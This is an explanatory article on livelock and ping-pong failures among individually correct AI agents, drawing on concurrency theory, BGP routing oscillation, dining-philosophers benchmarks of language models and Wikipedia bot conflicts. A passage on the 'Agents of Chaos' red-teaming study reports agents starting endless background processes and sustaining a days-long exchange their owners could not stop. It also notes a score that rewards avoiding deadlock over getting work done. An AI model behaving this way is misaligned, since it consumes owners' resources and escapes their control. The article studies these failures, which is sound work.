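# Detecting livelocks and ping-pong failures among individually correct AI agents

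## What does it mean for correct agents to get stuck together?

In a livelock, the parts of a system keep running but never finish their work. The term comes from the study of concurrent programs, whose parts run side by side. In a deadlock, which is better known, the parts stop because each is waiting for another. Both can happen to AI agents that share a task. For example, two agents may each follow a sensible rule and pass every test their developers set, but still send a customer's request back and forth until something outside them ends the run. Detecting these failures requires fairly exact definitions because several other problems look much the same from outside.

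### Agents, handoffs and traces

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions. The agents of most interest here are language models with written instructions and a set of tools. *OpenAI Agents SDK* (2025) describes OpenAI's library for building agents from just these parts. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, whether a programmer wrote the rule or a model learned it.

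A workflow joins several agents and fixes the routes a task may take among them. In the workflows Microsoft (2026) describes, the developer declares which agents may pass control to which others, and the models decide during the conversation when to make these transfers, called handoffs. Strands Agents' *Lesson 12*, a tutorial for another agent framework, stresses that a handoff differs from a function call because the agent that hands over a task is finished with it and does not get the result back. So there is no waiting caller to notice if the result never comes.

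The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what can happen next. A transition is a step from one state to another, and a trace is the sequence of states in one run. *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (Owicki and Lamport, 1982) builds each state from the values of the program's variables and the set of actions ready to run. It also treats every trace as infinite, by repeating the last state forever if a run finishes. This convention lets one set of definitions cover both runs that stop and runs that do not.

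### A ticket that never closes

Suppose a company has two agents working on customer accounts. An account may be locked, perhaps for suspected fraud, and may have an open dispute about a charge.

The billing agent must not settle a dispute on a locked account, since the person asking for the money could be the thief. If the account is locked, it hands the ticket to security. Otherwise it settles the dispute and closes the ticket. The security agent must not unlock an account with an open dispute, since the disputed charge could be evidence of fraud. If a dispute is open, it hands the ticket to billing. Otherwise it unlocks the account and closes the ticket.

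Most tickets cause no trouble. Billing settles a dispute on an unlocked account at once. If a locked account without a dispute lands with billing, one handoff takes it to security, which unlocks it and closes the ticket. The same goes for a disputed, unlocked account that starts with security. But take a ticket on an account that is both locked and disputed:

billing holds it (locked, disputed) → security holds it (locked, disputed) → billing holds it (locked, disputed) → …

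The third state is identical to the first. Each policy allows exactly one action in each state, so the agents must repeat the same actions, and the ticket circulates forever.

Neither agent has broken its rule, because billing never settles a dispute on a locked account and security never unlocks a disputed one at any point in the infinite trace. Both would also meet a service target such as "deal with every ticket in one step". A tester who gave the billing agent this ticket would mark the handoff as the right answer. Each agent is therefore individually correct, meaning that it meets its own specification when a tester runs it alone on the inputs that the specification covers.

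In this example, only billing can clear the dispute and only security can remove the lock, but each must wait for the other to act first. No permitted sequence of actions clears either one, so better handoffs would not help. Someone has to relax a rule or bring in a third party with the power to clear the dispute or remove the lock.

The blog post *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a more forgiving, hypothetical case. A customer complains of a charge for support that never came and also wants access restored. The support agent notices the charge and routes the request to billing; the billing agent notices the access problem and routes it back. Each agent could presumably do half the job, but they misjudge who owns a mixed request.

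### Deadlock, livelock and their neighbours

In a variation of the example, both agents have the ticket open, and each waits instead of handing it over. Billing waits for the lock to clear, security waits for the dispute to clear, and neither can act. This is a deadlock, a state in which no agent can act because each waits for another. A closed ticket also leaves the agents with nothing to do, but it isn't a deadlock because neither is waiting for the other.

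The classic analysis of deadlock, by Coffman and colleagues in 1971, gives four necessary conditions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on warehouse robots, restates them: exclusive control of resources, holding some while waiting for more, no forcible removal, and a circular chain of requests. The waiting agents meet all four if the lock and the dispute count as resources. Each agent has sole control of one and keeps it while waiting for the other agent's, nobody may override either agent, and each is waiting for the other.

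Researchers who count deadlocks often use the word more loosely. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem, in which neighbours at a round table share forks and each needs two to eat. It records a deadlock whenever every fork is held and nobody holds two, although a philosopher may still put a fork down. It also counts runs that reach a 30-step cap before everyone has eaten the required number of meals. When the philosophers took turns, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to wait so often that its runs ended in long standoffs at the cap. Such a standoff is a coordination failure, but it need not involve a circle of agents who cannot move.

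A livelock is an unending run in which agents keep acting but the task makes no progress. In the robot thesis's example, two storage machines reach for the same shelf, each retreats to let the other pass, and they repeat this indefinitely. A ping-pong failure is a livelock in which a task, or a change to it, goes back and forth between two or a few agents. The circulating ticket is one example, and two agents that keep reversing each other's edit to a document would be another. The storage machines are in a livelock but not a ping-pong failure, because nothing passes between them. Strands Agents, an agent framework, warns that nothing structural stops its agents from repeatedly passing a task among themselves, and Microsoft's *Use handoff orchestration* suggests avoiding handoffs where endless loops would be difficult to prevent.

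*Practical Livelock Analysis in Parameterized Unidirectional Rings* (2026) gives a sharper definition for processes arranged in a ring. A livelock is a run that returns the whole ring to the same configuration after some number of steps, N, without ever reaching a legitimate state. For the ticket, N is 2 and the only legitimate state is "closed". This test is convenient, and it misses no livelocks in a system with finitely many states, because any unending run must eventually repeat a state.

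It suits language models less well. The robot thesis points out that agents in a livelock may keep manoeuvring without ever revisiting an earlier state, and it reserves "oscillation" for patterns that recur. In the Strands Agents design, agents share the context that earlier agents have accumulated, so every pass lengthens the record that the next agent reads. That record is part of the state because it can influence the model's next choice. The state on the tenth visit is therefore strictly different from the state on the first, even though nothing about the account has changed.

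The distinction between deadlock and livelock also depends on what counts as an action. If the two waiting agents check the account once a minute, a log will show regular activity even though the customer is no better off. Whether to call this a deadlock with polling or a livelock is mostly a modelling choice.

Starvation is easier to distinguish from livelock. Suppose security always serves fraud alerts first, and the alerts keep coming. An ordinary ticket then waits in the queue forever while other tickets close. The system makes progress but passes over this ticket, whereas the circulating ticket gets constant attention. Better scheduling prevents starvation. Formal work often rules it out by assuming fairness, meaning that a choice available again and again is eventually taken. Owicki and Lamport build a version into their model, in which an action that is ready to run will eventually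 run. The queued ticket then gets its turn, but fairness doesn't help the circulating ticket, because neither settling nor unlocking ever becomes available.

Some writers apply "livelock" to a single agent. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) flags an episode as a livelock when one agent's tool calls repeat in a certain way. Such loops also waste money, but they have a different cause from loops between correct agents. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that asks a language model for a plan, rejects any reply it cannot parse, and asks again with no cap on the retries. Testing that planner alone, with replies that are always malformed, would expose the fault. No such test could find a fault in the billing agent, because it behaves correctly.

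Back-and-forth between agents can be useful. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a workflow in which two language models independently judge whether a patient's notes support a diagnosis such as sepsis, then exchange verdicts and reasons until they agree or reach a round limit. An observer who saw only the messages might mistake this for ping-pong. Useful back-and-forth differs from ping-pong in that something that matters changes between rounds.

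Alpern and Schneider (1985) note in *Defining Liveness* that a proof that something good eventually happens depends on a "well-foundedness argument". In the simplest case, this means finding a quantity that falls with each step and cannot fall for ever. In the medical workflow, the number of rounds left is such a quantity, although it guarantees only that the exchange ends, not that the models agree. For the ticket, one might count the obstacles to closing it, but that count does not fall, because two obstacles remain after every handoff. For open-ended work such as code review, nobody may know a suitable quantity, and then a slow review and a livelock can look alike for quite a while.

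### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport introduced both terms for concurrent programs in 1977, in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. Alpern and Schneider later defined both, and their definition of liveness follows. Let P be a property.

- P is a safety property if every infinite trace that violates P contains a point of no return: after some finite number of states, no continuation whatever would satisfy P.
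- P is a liveness property if every finite trace, whatever has happened in it, has some continuation that would satisfy P.

Deadlock freedom is a safety property, so when billing and security end up waiting for each other, an observer can point to the step in the trace where the violation occurred. "Every task is eventually closed" is a liveness property, and no finite trace can show that it has been violated. Even after forty thousand handoffs, the next event could still close the circulating ticket.

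The ticket plainly will not close, but we know this from the two policies, which a log of past handoffs does not contain. The definition ranges over all sequences of states, including those the system could never produce, so the log alone cannot rule out that the ticket closes later. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a user of an agent framework who complained that "tasks repeat in a loop, aggregator never runs, process never completes". The complaint was very likely justified, but the user could not have established "never" by watching the system, however long they watched.

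The two properties also catch different failures. The circulating ticket satisfies deadlock freedom, because some agent can always act, but it violates eventual closure. The deadlocked ticket violates both, because its last state repeats forever with the ticket open.

Developers can replace the liveness property with a safety property by adding a numerical bound. For example, "Every ticket closes within ten handoffs" is a safety property, and an eleventh handoff visibly violates it. A turn limit, which stops a run after a fixed number of turns, enforces this kind of bound. However, a slow but productive task also violates the bound. When the limit stops a run, the handoffs end, but the ticket stays open and the dispute remains unresolved.

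Safety is easy to guarantee without liveness. Lamport notes in *Session 9 Liveness* that an algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section (the stretch of code that only one process may run at a time) trivially keeps two processes from being there together. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a less trivial case in *LoopSkill*. They built a control layer for coding agents that refuses to advance a task unless the evidence for each step, such as the exact patch and its review, matches the current records. Seven of its 19 scored runs produced a correct patch, but none of the 19 reached the final acknowledgement. The runs failed to finish within a 30-minute budget, and some might have finished with more time. Although the study was small, exploratory and cut short by its organisers, completing none of 19 runs is a poor result for a system whose checks were meant to make completion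 trustworthy.

### In what sense the failure is emergent

People often call such failures emergent, which can make them sound more mysterious than they are. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, uses the word for behaviour that is hard to predict from the behaviour of the components. Dabrowski and Mills (2006), in *A Program of Work for Understanding Emergent Behavior in Global Grid Systems*, use it more strictly, for behaviour that one cannot deduce directly from analysing the individual components.

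The ticket fits the second definition only if "individual" means one at a time, because anyone who reads both rules together can deduce the loop in a minute, and a program can find it by searching the example's few states. It is enough here to use "emergent" in a narrower sense, meaning that the fault lies in the combination and not in any agent's own specification. Telephone engineers had already found such faults, which they called feature interactions, in call features that worked alone but failed together. The billing team's specification doesn't cover when security may unlock an account, and the security team's doesn't cover when billing may settle a dispute, so either team could review its own document line by line and find nothing to correct.

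## Why does testing each agent alone miss the failure?

A tester who runs the billing agent alone still needs something to stand in for the security agent, because billing hands tickets to it. This is usually a stub, a few lines of code that return a canned reply. The test therefore shows only that billing closes its tickets if security behaves like the stub. The security team's tests, which use a stub for billing, are conditional in the same way. Whether two such results together show that the whole system works is an old question about concurrent programs, and the answer differs for safety and liveness.

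### Circular assumptions

In assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer proves that a component provides some guarantee as long as its environment, meaning everything it interacts with, satisfies some assumption. An assumption is nearly always necessary. For example, a circuit cannot produce proper outputs if an input line carries a voltage halfway between 0 and 1 (Abadi and Lamport, *Conjoining Specifications*, 1995). The difficulty is that each component is part of the others' environments (Abadi and Lamport, *Composing Specifications*, 1993), so the components' guarantees depend on each other. This apparently circular reasoning is sometimes valid.

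Abadi and Lamport use two tiny processes to show when testing each agent alone misses the failure. One controls a variable c and keeps copying the value of d into it. The other controls d and keeps copying the value of c into it. Both variables start at 0.

Suppose the process that controls c keeps it at 0 as long as d is 0, and the process that controls d keeps it at 0 as long as c is 0. Then the safety properties "c is always 0" and "d is always 0" both hold. If either variable ever changed, one of them would have to change first, and the process that controls it would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held. Neither process does that, so neither variable ever changes.

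The argument about which process broke a guarantee first fails for liveness properties such as "c is eventually 1" and "d is eventually 1". If d becomes 1, the process that controls c will copy the 1, and vice versa. Both conditional guarantees are true, but when the processes run together they copy zeros forever. There is no moment at which "eventually" becomes false, so neither process can be the first to break its guarantee. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission".

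Even for safety properties, Abadi and Lamport require a component's guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption about its environment. The simpler formula, "the assumption implies the guarantee", would allow a component to break its guarantee first if its environment later broke the assumption. The extra step also lets the proof proceed one step at a time.

Components can depend on each other for liveness and still work. *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) examines a processor that executes instructions out of order. An instruction finishes only if its inputs eventually arrive, and its inputs arrive only if other instructions eventually finish. The proof avoids circularity because the instruction producing a value always enters the processor at least one time unit before the instruction consuming it. To prove that instructions arriving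 at time t eventually finish, the proof assumes this only for producers that arrived by t − 1. The chain of dependencies must end because it runs backwards in time. A model checker (a program that exhaustively searches a model's states) completed the proof in 3.2 seconds on a 1990s desktop processor.

A system may be free of livelock even if an engineer cannot find a compositional proof that it is. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several sound compositional rules cannot prove certain true statements, typically liveness properties.

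### What the billing and security tests assume

The two agents' rules on settling and unlocking are safety properties. Each holds whatever the other agent does, so both still hold when the agents run together. A review that checks only whether the agents obey their rules will therefore correctly pass the combined system.

The trouble is with closing the ticket. For an account that is both locked and disputed, the teams can truthfully state the following:

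- Billing will settle the dispute if the lock eventually comes off.
- Security will remove the lock if somebody eventually settles the dispute.

This is the example of c and d again. McMillan's solution does not work here because both conditions concern the same account at the same time.

Suppose the billing team tests what happens after the handoff, using a stub in place of the security agent. The stub accepts the locked, disputed ticket and returns it with the lock removed, billing settles the dispute, and the test passes. But the real security agent never unlocks a disputed account, so it could never give that reply. The security team can make the same mistake with a stub that settles disputes on locked accounts. If a team instead ends its test at the handoff, it assumes that whichever agent receives the ticket will finish it. In each case, the team relies on behavior that the other team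 hasn't promised.

*Interfaces for Modular Feature Verification* (Li, Krishnamurthi and Fisler, 2002) describes a similar problem in email software with features such as forwarding, encryption, automatic replies and anonymous remailing. One requirement was that messages must not go back and forth forever. Each requirement held in the feature that implemented it but failed when that feature was combined with a particular other feature.

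Some of those failures concerned safety. For example, the remailer hides the sender's identity, and a feature that adds digital signatures reveals it. This does not contradict Abadi and Lamport, because circular reasoning about safety works only if each component's assumptions are guaranteed by the others. The signing feature never guaranteed anonymity, so the remailer's assumption was unsupported.

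Blundell, Fisler and colleagues later studied the same email features in *Parameterized Interfaces for Open System Verification of Product Lines* and concluded that most checks of single features "are (and must be) inconclusive". There are far too many combinations to check each one in full, so they propose analysing each feature once to generate a constraint on whatever follows it, then checking the constraints when somebody assembles a product. Billing's constraint might be "whoever receives a locked, disputed ticket must close it or return it unlocked". Anyone who compared that with security's rule would see the conflict at once, but they would need both documents to do so.

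### Three networks that cannot settle

Internet routing is a harder case, with tens of thousands of parties and rules that are often private. The internet consists of separately run networks (autonomous systems) that exchange routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network sends its neighbours the route it currently uses to a destination. It selects the route its operator ranks highest among those its neighbours offer. The ranking may reflect contracts or costs and can put a long route above a short one.

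Varadhan and colleagues observed in 1996 that when networks each rank routes by their own policies, the routes can oscillate forever. Griffin and Wilfong, in *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties* (1999), stress that this oscillation does not imply misconfiguration, since every policy involved may be "locally reasonable". They give a three-network example called BAD GADGET.

Picture a triangle of networks A, B and C with the destination D in the middle. Every network has a direct link to D and a link to each of the other two. The operators rank their routes as follows and refuse all others:

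- A prefers to go through C to D, and otherwise goes direct.
- B prefers to go through A to D, and otherwise goes direct.
- C prefers to go through B to D, and otherwise goes direct.

An indirect route is available only while the neighbour on it sends traffic directly to D. For example, if C starts going through B, A loses the route A–C–D, and A's operator does not accept the longer route A–C–B–D.

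Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan (2005), in *Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence*, start from a position in which A and C go direct and B goes through A. The routes then change like this:

| Step | Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting position | direct | via A | direct |
| 1 | C is direct, so A switches to its preferred route | via C | via A (broken) | direct |
| 2 | B has lost its route through A and goes direct | via C | direct | direct |
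| 3 | B is direct, so C switches to its preferred route | via C (broken) | direct | via B |
| 4 | A has lost its route through C and goes direct | direct | direct | via B |
| 5 | A is direct, so B switches to its preferred route | direct | via A | via B (broken) |
| 6 | C has lost its route through B and goes direct | direct | via A | direct |

Step 6 returns the networks to their starting position. In every row, exactly one network has a reason to change, so updating them in a different order cannot end the cycle.

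The networks cannot settle from any starting point, because no combination of their choices is stable. A keeps its route only if it goes through C while C goes direct, or goes direct while C does not, so A's choice must be the opposite of C's. By the same reasoning, B's choice must be the opposite of A's, and C's must be the opposite of B's. All three choices would have to differ from one another, which is impossible with only two options. Griffin and Wilfong reach the same conclusion by going through the sixteen possible routing trees, which symmetry reduces to six cases.

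An engineer testing network A alone would announce a fixed route from C and check that A picked the best route available. A would pass every such test. But these tests keep C's route fixed whatever A does, when in fact A's choice affects B's, B's affects C's, and C's affects A's.

Game theorists study this pattern too. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) examines cycles of best responses that no player has a reason to leave, including six-step cycles in two well-known games. It proves that such cycles are stable under best-response dynamics and under the replicator dynamic, a standard model in which successful strategies gradually become more common. At least under those two models, we should not expect players to escape the cycles by learning.

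Griffin and Wilfong admit that BAD GADGET looks contrived, so they offer a more plausible system called SURPRISE. Three networks reach a popular website through a fourth, high-quality network, and this arrangement is stable. Each also has a backup rule that prefers a neighbour's route over a poor-quality link. One of these rules is out of date because the administrators have been busy with other problems. If the link between the high-quality network and the website fails, the backup rules take effect and the three networks are in BAD GADGET. Even a test of the whole system would have missed this unless it included cutting that link.

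It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Griffin and Wilfong knew of no real instability caused by such a conflict. Three years later, in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002) still could not say whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability others had observed.

### How hard is it to check in advance?

With three networks, we can check every case by hand. Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a stable assignment exists in larger systems is NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed assignment, but no known method finds one, or shows that none exists, in a reasonable time for every large system.

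The proof represents a logic puzzle as a system of networks. If two networks each prefer to go through the other, there are two stable outcomes, so the pair can represent a variable that is true or false. For every condition in the puzzle, the proof adds a copy of a simplified BAD GADGET that settles only if the variables satisfy the condition. The system has a stable assignment exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A general method for checking whether routing policies have a stable assignment would therefore also solve all such puzzles.

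Networks may never reach a stable assignment even when one exists. In the earlier example of two networks that each prefer to go through the other, if both go direct, both see a better route and switch at the same moment. Both new routes then fail, and both networks return to going direct. The two storage machines that kept retreating from the same shelf had the same problem, even though either could have gone first. Griffin and Wilfong think this oscillation is unlikely to last, because it ends as soon as one network updates alone. They also construct a system, PRECARIOUS, that has exactly one stable assignment but can still enter an oscillation it cannot leave.

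Whether a system can oscillate is a separate question from whether it has a stable assignment. In *The complexity of game dynamics*, Fabrikant and Papadimitriou (2008) proved that deciding whether a system can oscillate is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, and most researchers believe it is much larger than NP. Roughly, oscillation is the harder question because a stable assignment is short enough to write down and check, whereas an oscillation may pass through an astronomical number of states before it repeats.

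*Searching for Stability in Interdomain Routing* (Sami, Schapira and Zohar, 2009) shows that if a routing system has two or more stable assignments, some order of updates makes it oscillate forever, even if every network in it keeps getting its turn. A guarantee against oscillation therefore requires exactly one stable assignment, but PRECARIOUS shows that this is not sufficient.

These are worst-case results, and a small agent workflow may be easy to check. In practice, a checker also needs everybody's policies, and Griffin and colleagues note that network operators do not widely share theirs, or publish them only in part. The alternative is to act while the system runs. Routers can suppress routes that change too often, but this only makes the oscillation run in "slow motion", and an operator still cannot tell a policy conflict from a faulty router. Griffin and Wilfong later designed a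 protocol extension in which each route carries a history of the changes that led to it. If a policy conflict causes an oscillation, the history contains a cycle that identifies the networks involved.

### Rules that guarantee stability, and their price

Operators could restrict their policies so that oscillation cannot occur, instead of checking each system. The best-known condition is that the system contains no "dispute wheel", a term from Griffin and colleagues. A dispute wheel is a ring of networks in which each has its own route to the destination but ranks it no higher than going along the ring to the next network and using that network's route. BAD GADGET is a dispute wheel with three spokes. A system with no dispute wheel has exactly one stable assignment, always reaches it, and still does so after any set of links fails.

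The proof that routing settles when there is no dispute wheel works by showing that any oscillation implies one. Suppose a network keeps changing its route even though it can fall back on one that leads directly to networks that have settled. It leaves that route only for a better one, which must pass through another network that keeps changing. The same argument then applies to that second network, and so on. Because there are finitely many networks, repeating the argument eventually leads back to one already visited, and the path traced is a dispute wheel.

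Ranking routes by length rules out dispute wheels. Give every link a positive length. Let Qᵢ be the length of network i's own route and Rᵢ the distance along the ring to the next network. A dispute wheel requires, for every i,

Rᵢ + Qᵢ₊₁ ≤ Qᵢ.

If we add these inequalities around the ring, the Q terms cancel and the sum of the Rᵢ is at most zero, which is impossible for positive lengths. All the networks use the same measure of distance, so a path around the ring can't get closer to the destination at every step.

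Operators would have to give up a lot for this guarantee, since they often have good business reasons to prefer a longer route. Gao and Rexford proposed less strict rules, which classify each neighbour as a customer, a provider or a peer. According to Feamster and colleagues, the rules require a network to prefer routes through its customers to routes through its peers, and restrict which routes it announces to whom. The customer relationships must also form a hierarchy. These rules exclude dispute wheels and resemble what operators mostly do anyway, and *On incremental deployability* (2018) credits this common practice with keeping the internet mostly stable. Sami and colleagues prove that networks following the rules also settle fairly quickly, in a number of rounds at most roughly twice the length of the longest chain of customers and providers. They put that length at around five.

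Even these rules can be awkward, because they can let a contract about one group of destinations dictate a provider's choices about another. In 2001 the provider PSINet ended its direct connection with another provider, AboveNet, which then couldn't reach PSINet's customers. AboveNet restored the connection by buying service from a third company, Verio, for those destinations only. Feamster and colleagues point out that this made AboveNet a customer of Verio, so the rules obliged Verio to prefer AboveNet's routes to AboveNet's own destinations over any others.

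Feamster and colleagues then show that operators have few safe options if each sets its ranking independently and announces its routes to whomever it likes. If operators may rank a route above one that is two hops shorter, some combination of permitted rankings and announcements will oscillate. If they may rank a route above one that is just one hop shorter, a dispute wheel can arise, and the usual proof of stability no longer applies. Operators who want guaranteed stability without coordinating are more or less limited to shortest paths. This limit also rules out some harmless policies, because a system with a dispute wheel may still be stable.

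For the billing and security agents, a hierarchy could let tickets move from billing to security but never back, which would end the ping-pong. But security has no fallback comparable to the direct route that the networks in BAD GADGET can always use. It would be stuck with a locked, disputed account that it isn't allowed to unlock or pass on.

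## How often do language-model agents get stuck?

Nobody yet knows how often agents in real use get stuck together. Researchers have measured deadlock in a laboratory puzzle, where the rate ranges from 0% to 100% depending on the set-up. Most evidence on livelock comes from single cases, several of which look less like livelock when examined closely.

### Deadlock at the dining table

The most detailed measurements come from *DPBench*, the dining-philosophers test. Hasan and BusiReddyGari seat five copies of one language model around a table with five forks, one between each pair of neighbours. At each step, every copy sees who holds the two forks next to it. It can grab the left or right fork, release what it holds, or wait. A copy that ends a step with both forks eats and puts them back. The instructions explain what deadlock is and ask the copies to avoid it, but don't suggest how.

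In the harder version, all five philosophers choose at the same time and cannot talk. If two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. In the easier version, they take turns. A control picks its actions at random.

| Model | Runs of each version | Deadlock, all at once | Deadlock, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% |
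| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% |
| Random choice | 30 | 13% | 0% |

The samples are small. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of 20 runs when all the agents acted at once, which is compatible with a true rate from 11% to 47%. GPT-5.2 may therefore be no worse than random choice. The order of the models in the middle of the table isn't reliable either, and none of these models is still current.

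Still, no model did better than random choice, probably because copies of one model tend to make the same decision in identical situations. Suppose each philosopher sees two free forks and grabs the left one. This is sensible, since the philosopher could eat one step later if the neighbours stayed still. But when all five do it at once, every fork is taken and nobody has two. Random choosers seldom all make the same move. The two networks that kept switching routes at the same moment had the same problem.

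Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, changing one condition at a time while the agents still acted simultaneously.

| Change | Runs | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% |
| Instructions no longer state a goal | 20 | 100% |
| Philosophers remember the last three steps | 20 | 85% |
| One round of messages before each step | 30 | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% |
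| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% |
| Instructions to predict what the neighbours will do | 20 | 5% |
| Instructions to hold back now and then | 20 | 0% |
| Instructions on which fork to grab first | 20 | 0% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10% |

A single round of messages barely helped. All five philosophers announce their plans at the same time, so they may learn of a clash but can't negotiate before acting. With three rounds, they can revise their plans and settle on different moves. They then followed their announced plans only 76% of the time, but that was apparently enough. The three rounds required four to five times as many calls to the model.

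One extra paragraph of instructions worked about as well and needed no extra calls. One such instruction told even-numbered philosophers to start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left, and to wait if their first fork was taken. Philosophers 0 and 1 therefore both start with the fork between them, and whoever fails to get it holds nothing while waiting, so the five can never end up with one fork each. Each of the 20 runs under this rule produced exactly 22 meals, compared with an average of about four without it. The instruction to hold back now and then also prevented deadlock, but the philosophers ate only about eight meals per run.

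Doubling the number of philosophers from five to ten helped because a complete lock requires every philosopher to end up with exactly one fork, which is less likely with ten than with five. Llama 4 Maverick also improved, from 77% to 17%.

Under the same protocol, Gemini deadlocked in 90% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 25%, a gap too wide to attribute to chance. This weakens Hasan and BusiReddyGari's conclusion that the protocol, not the model's capability, decides whether a model coordinates or deadlocks. The protocol clearly matters a great deal, at least for Gemini, but most of the remedies were tried only on that model. Even 0 deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

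These remedies also rely on there being an order in which every agent can finish, which not every workflow has. Telling the philosophers a suitable order is enough for them all to eat, but no order would have let billing and security both finish.

### No deadlock and no meals

Taking turns failed for two models, though it looks like a simple cure in the first table. In Claude's standoffs, the philosophers alternated between waiting and trying to grab unavailable forks, and none of them released a fork. If a failed grab counts as an action, these runs could equally be livelocks.

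*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), a later study by the same pair, tests newer models and counts a deadlock more strictly, only when every philosopher holds exactly one fork and is waiting for the other. The philosophers act one at a time, in an order that changes every round. In 30 runs per model with five philosophers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked 10% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 30% and GPT-5.4 53%. The two studies' tests differ in their actions, instructions and length, so we can't infer that models have become worse at taking turns. Still, turn-taking alone seems to offer little protection against deadlock.

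Mistral-Small, a smaller open model, deadlocked in only 17% of its 30 runs, far less often than GPT-5.4, yet no philosopher ate in any run. In 25 runs, then, the philosophers avoided deadlock but still never ate. They chose the "think" action, which does nothing, only 6% of the time, so they weren't simply idling.

This is the closest either study comes to measuring livelock, but the runs are too short to confirm it. Each philosopher gets five turns, and a meal takes at least three: two to pick up the forks and one to eat. A philosopher who has not eaten after five turns may be in a livelock or may just be slow.

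The scoring gave a run one point for avoiding deadlock, whether or not anyone ate, and comparatively little for meals. Mistral-Small therefore averaged 0.83, while GPT-5.4, which did produce meals, averaged 0.45. Lamport's point about critical sections applies here too, because anyone who selects or trains agents on such a score may get agents that avoid deadlock and achieve nothing. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained another open model, Qwen3-14B, on this score, it deadlocked in 90% of runs, compared with 87% before training, and ate even less. They ran the training only once, so the score may not be the cause.

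### Conversations that run on

Livelock should be easier to see in long conversations. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents their own computers, email accounts and chat access, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. In one case, which began by accident, two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more. Without that user, the exchange would presumably have stopped.

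The researchers then tried to produce a real loop between two agents called Ash and Flux. They first asked Ash alone to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. Next they asked it to write the time of each check into the file it was checking, so that every check would cause another change. Ash wrote two small background programs that would run forever, reported that the set-up was complete, and moved on. Those programs loop, but they are ordinary code and involve no second agent.

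For the third attempt, they asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code so the two could compare. Ash worked out what was happening but did not step in. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation by itself.

In the last attempt, which succeeded, the researchers told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

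This is worrying for an owner, because the person who started the exchange did not own the agents and nothing in the system ended it. But it is weaker evidence about livelock than it sounds, because the agents were following the researchers' instructions, which required each agent to ask a question and the other to answer it. They had no task on which they could fail to make progress, and they even produced a protocol for coordinating with each other, though nobody had asked for one. The exchange also used few tokens, under 7,000 a day.

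In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) had a programmer agent write C code for "a mathematical game of Fibonacci" while a designer agent suggested improvements. They tried 12 pairings of seven open models and let them talk for up to 10,000 rounds. Neither agent had instructions about when to stop.

Eight of the 12 pairs fell into repetition, including two whose behavior looks very much like livelock. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 repeated themselves for 9,730 rounds and never produced a correct program. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 had a correct program at the start, lost it after three rounds, and repeated themselves for 9,678 rounds.

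But the only pair to succeed, two copies of DeepSeek-R1, also repeated itself for 7,655 rounds. It wrote a correct program in the first round and kept it to the end. Basu and colleagues suggest that repetition can sometimes be gradual refinement. That seems doubtful here, because their measurements of text similarity show the programmer echoing the designer's messages almost exactly. More likely, the work was done and neither agent had a way to end the conversation. A monitor that only counted repetitions would have treated this success like the two failed pairs that repeated themselves. It would also have missed the four pairs that failed without repeating themselves, including one that ended with both agents saying goodbye.

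### When bots undo each other's work

Researchers had already argued about how to interpret repetition among much simpler programs. Wikipedia's volunteers run bots that make routine edits, such as repairing links. Any editor, human or bot, can revert an edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) counted reverts between bots in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor reverted other humans about three times. The paper interpreted the mutual reverts as fights, some of them years long, between programs meant to be helpful. If that is right, they were ping-pong failures on a large scale.

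In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis. They also looked at what the bots were doing in each case and why, using sources such as the comments bots leave with their edits. They found some real conflicts, but the great majority of the reverts were routine maintenance.

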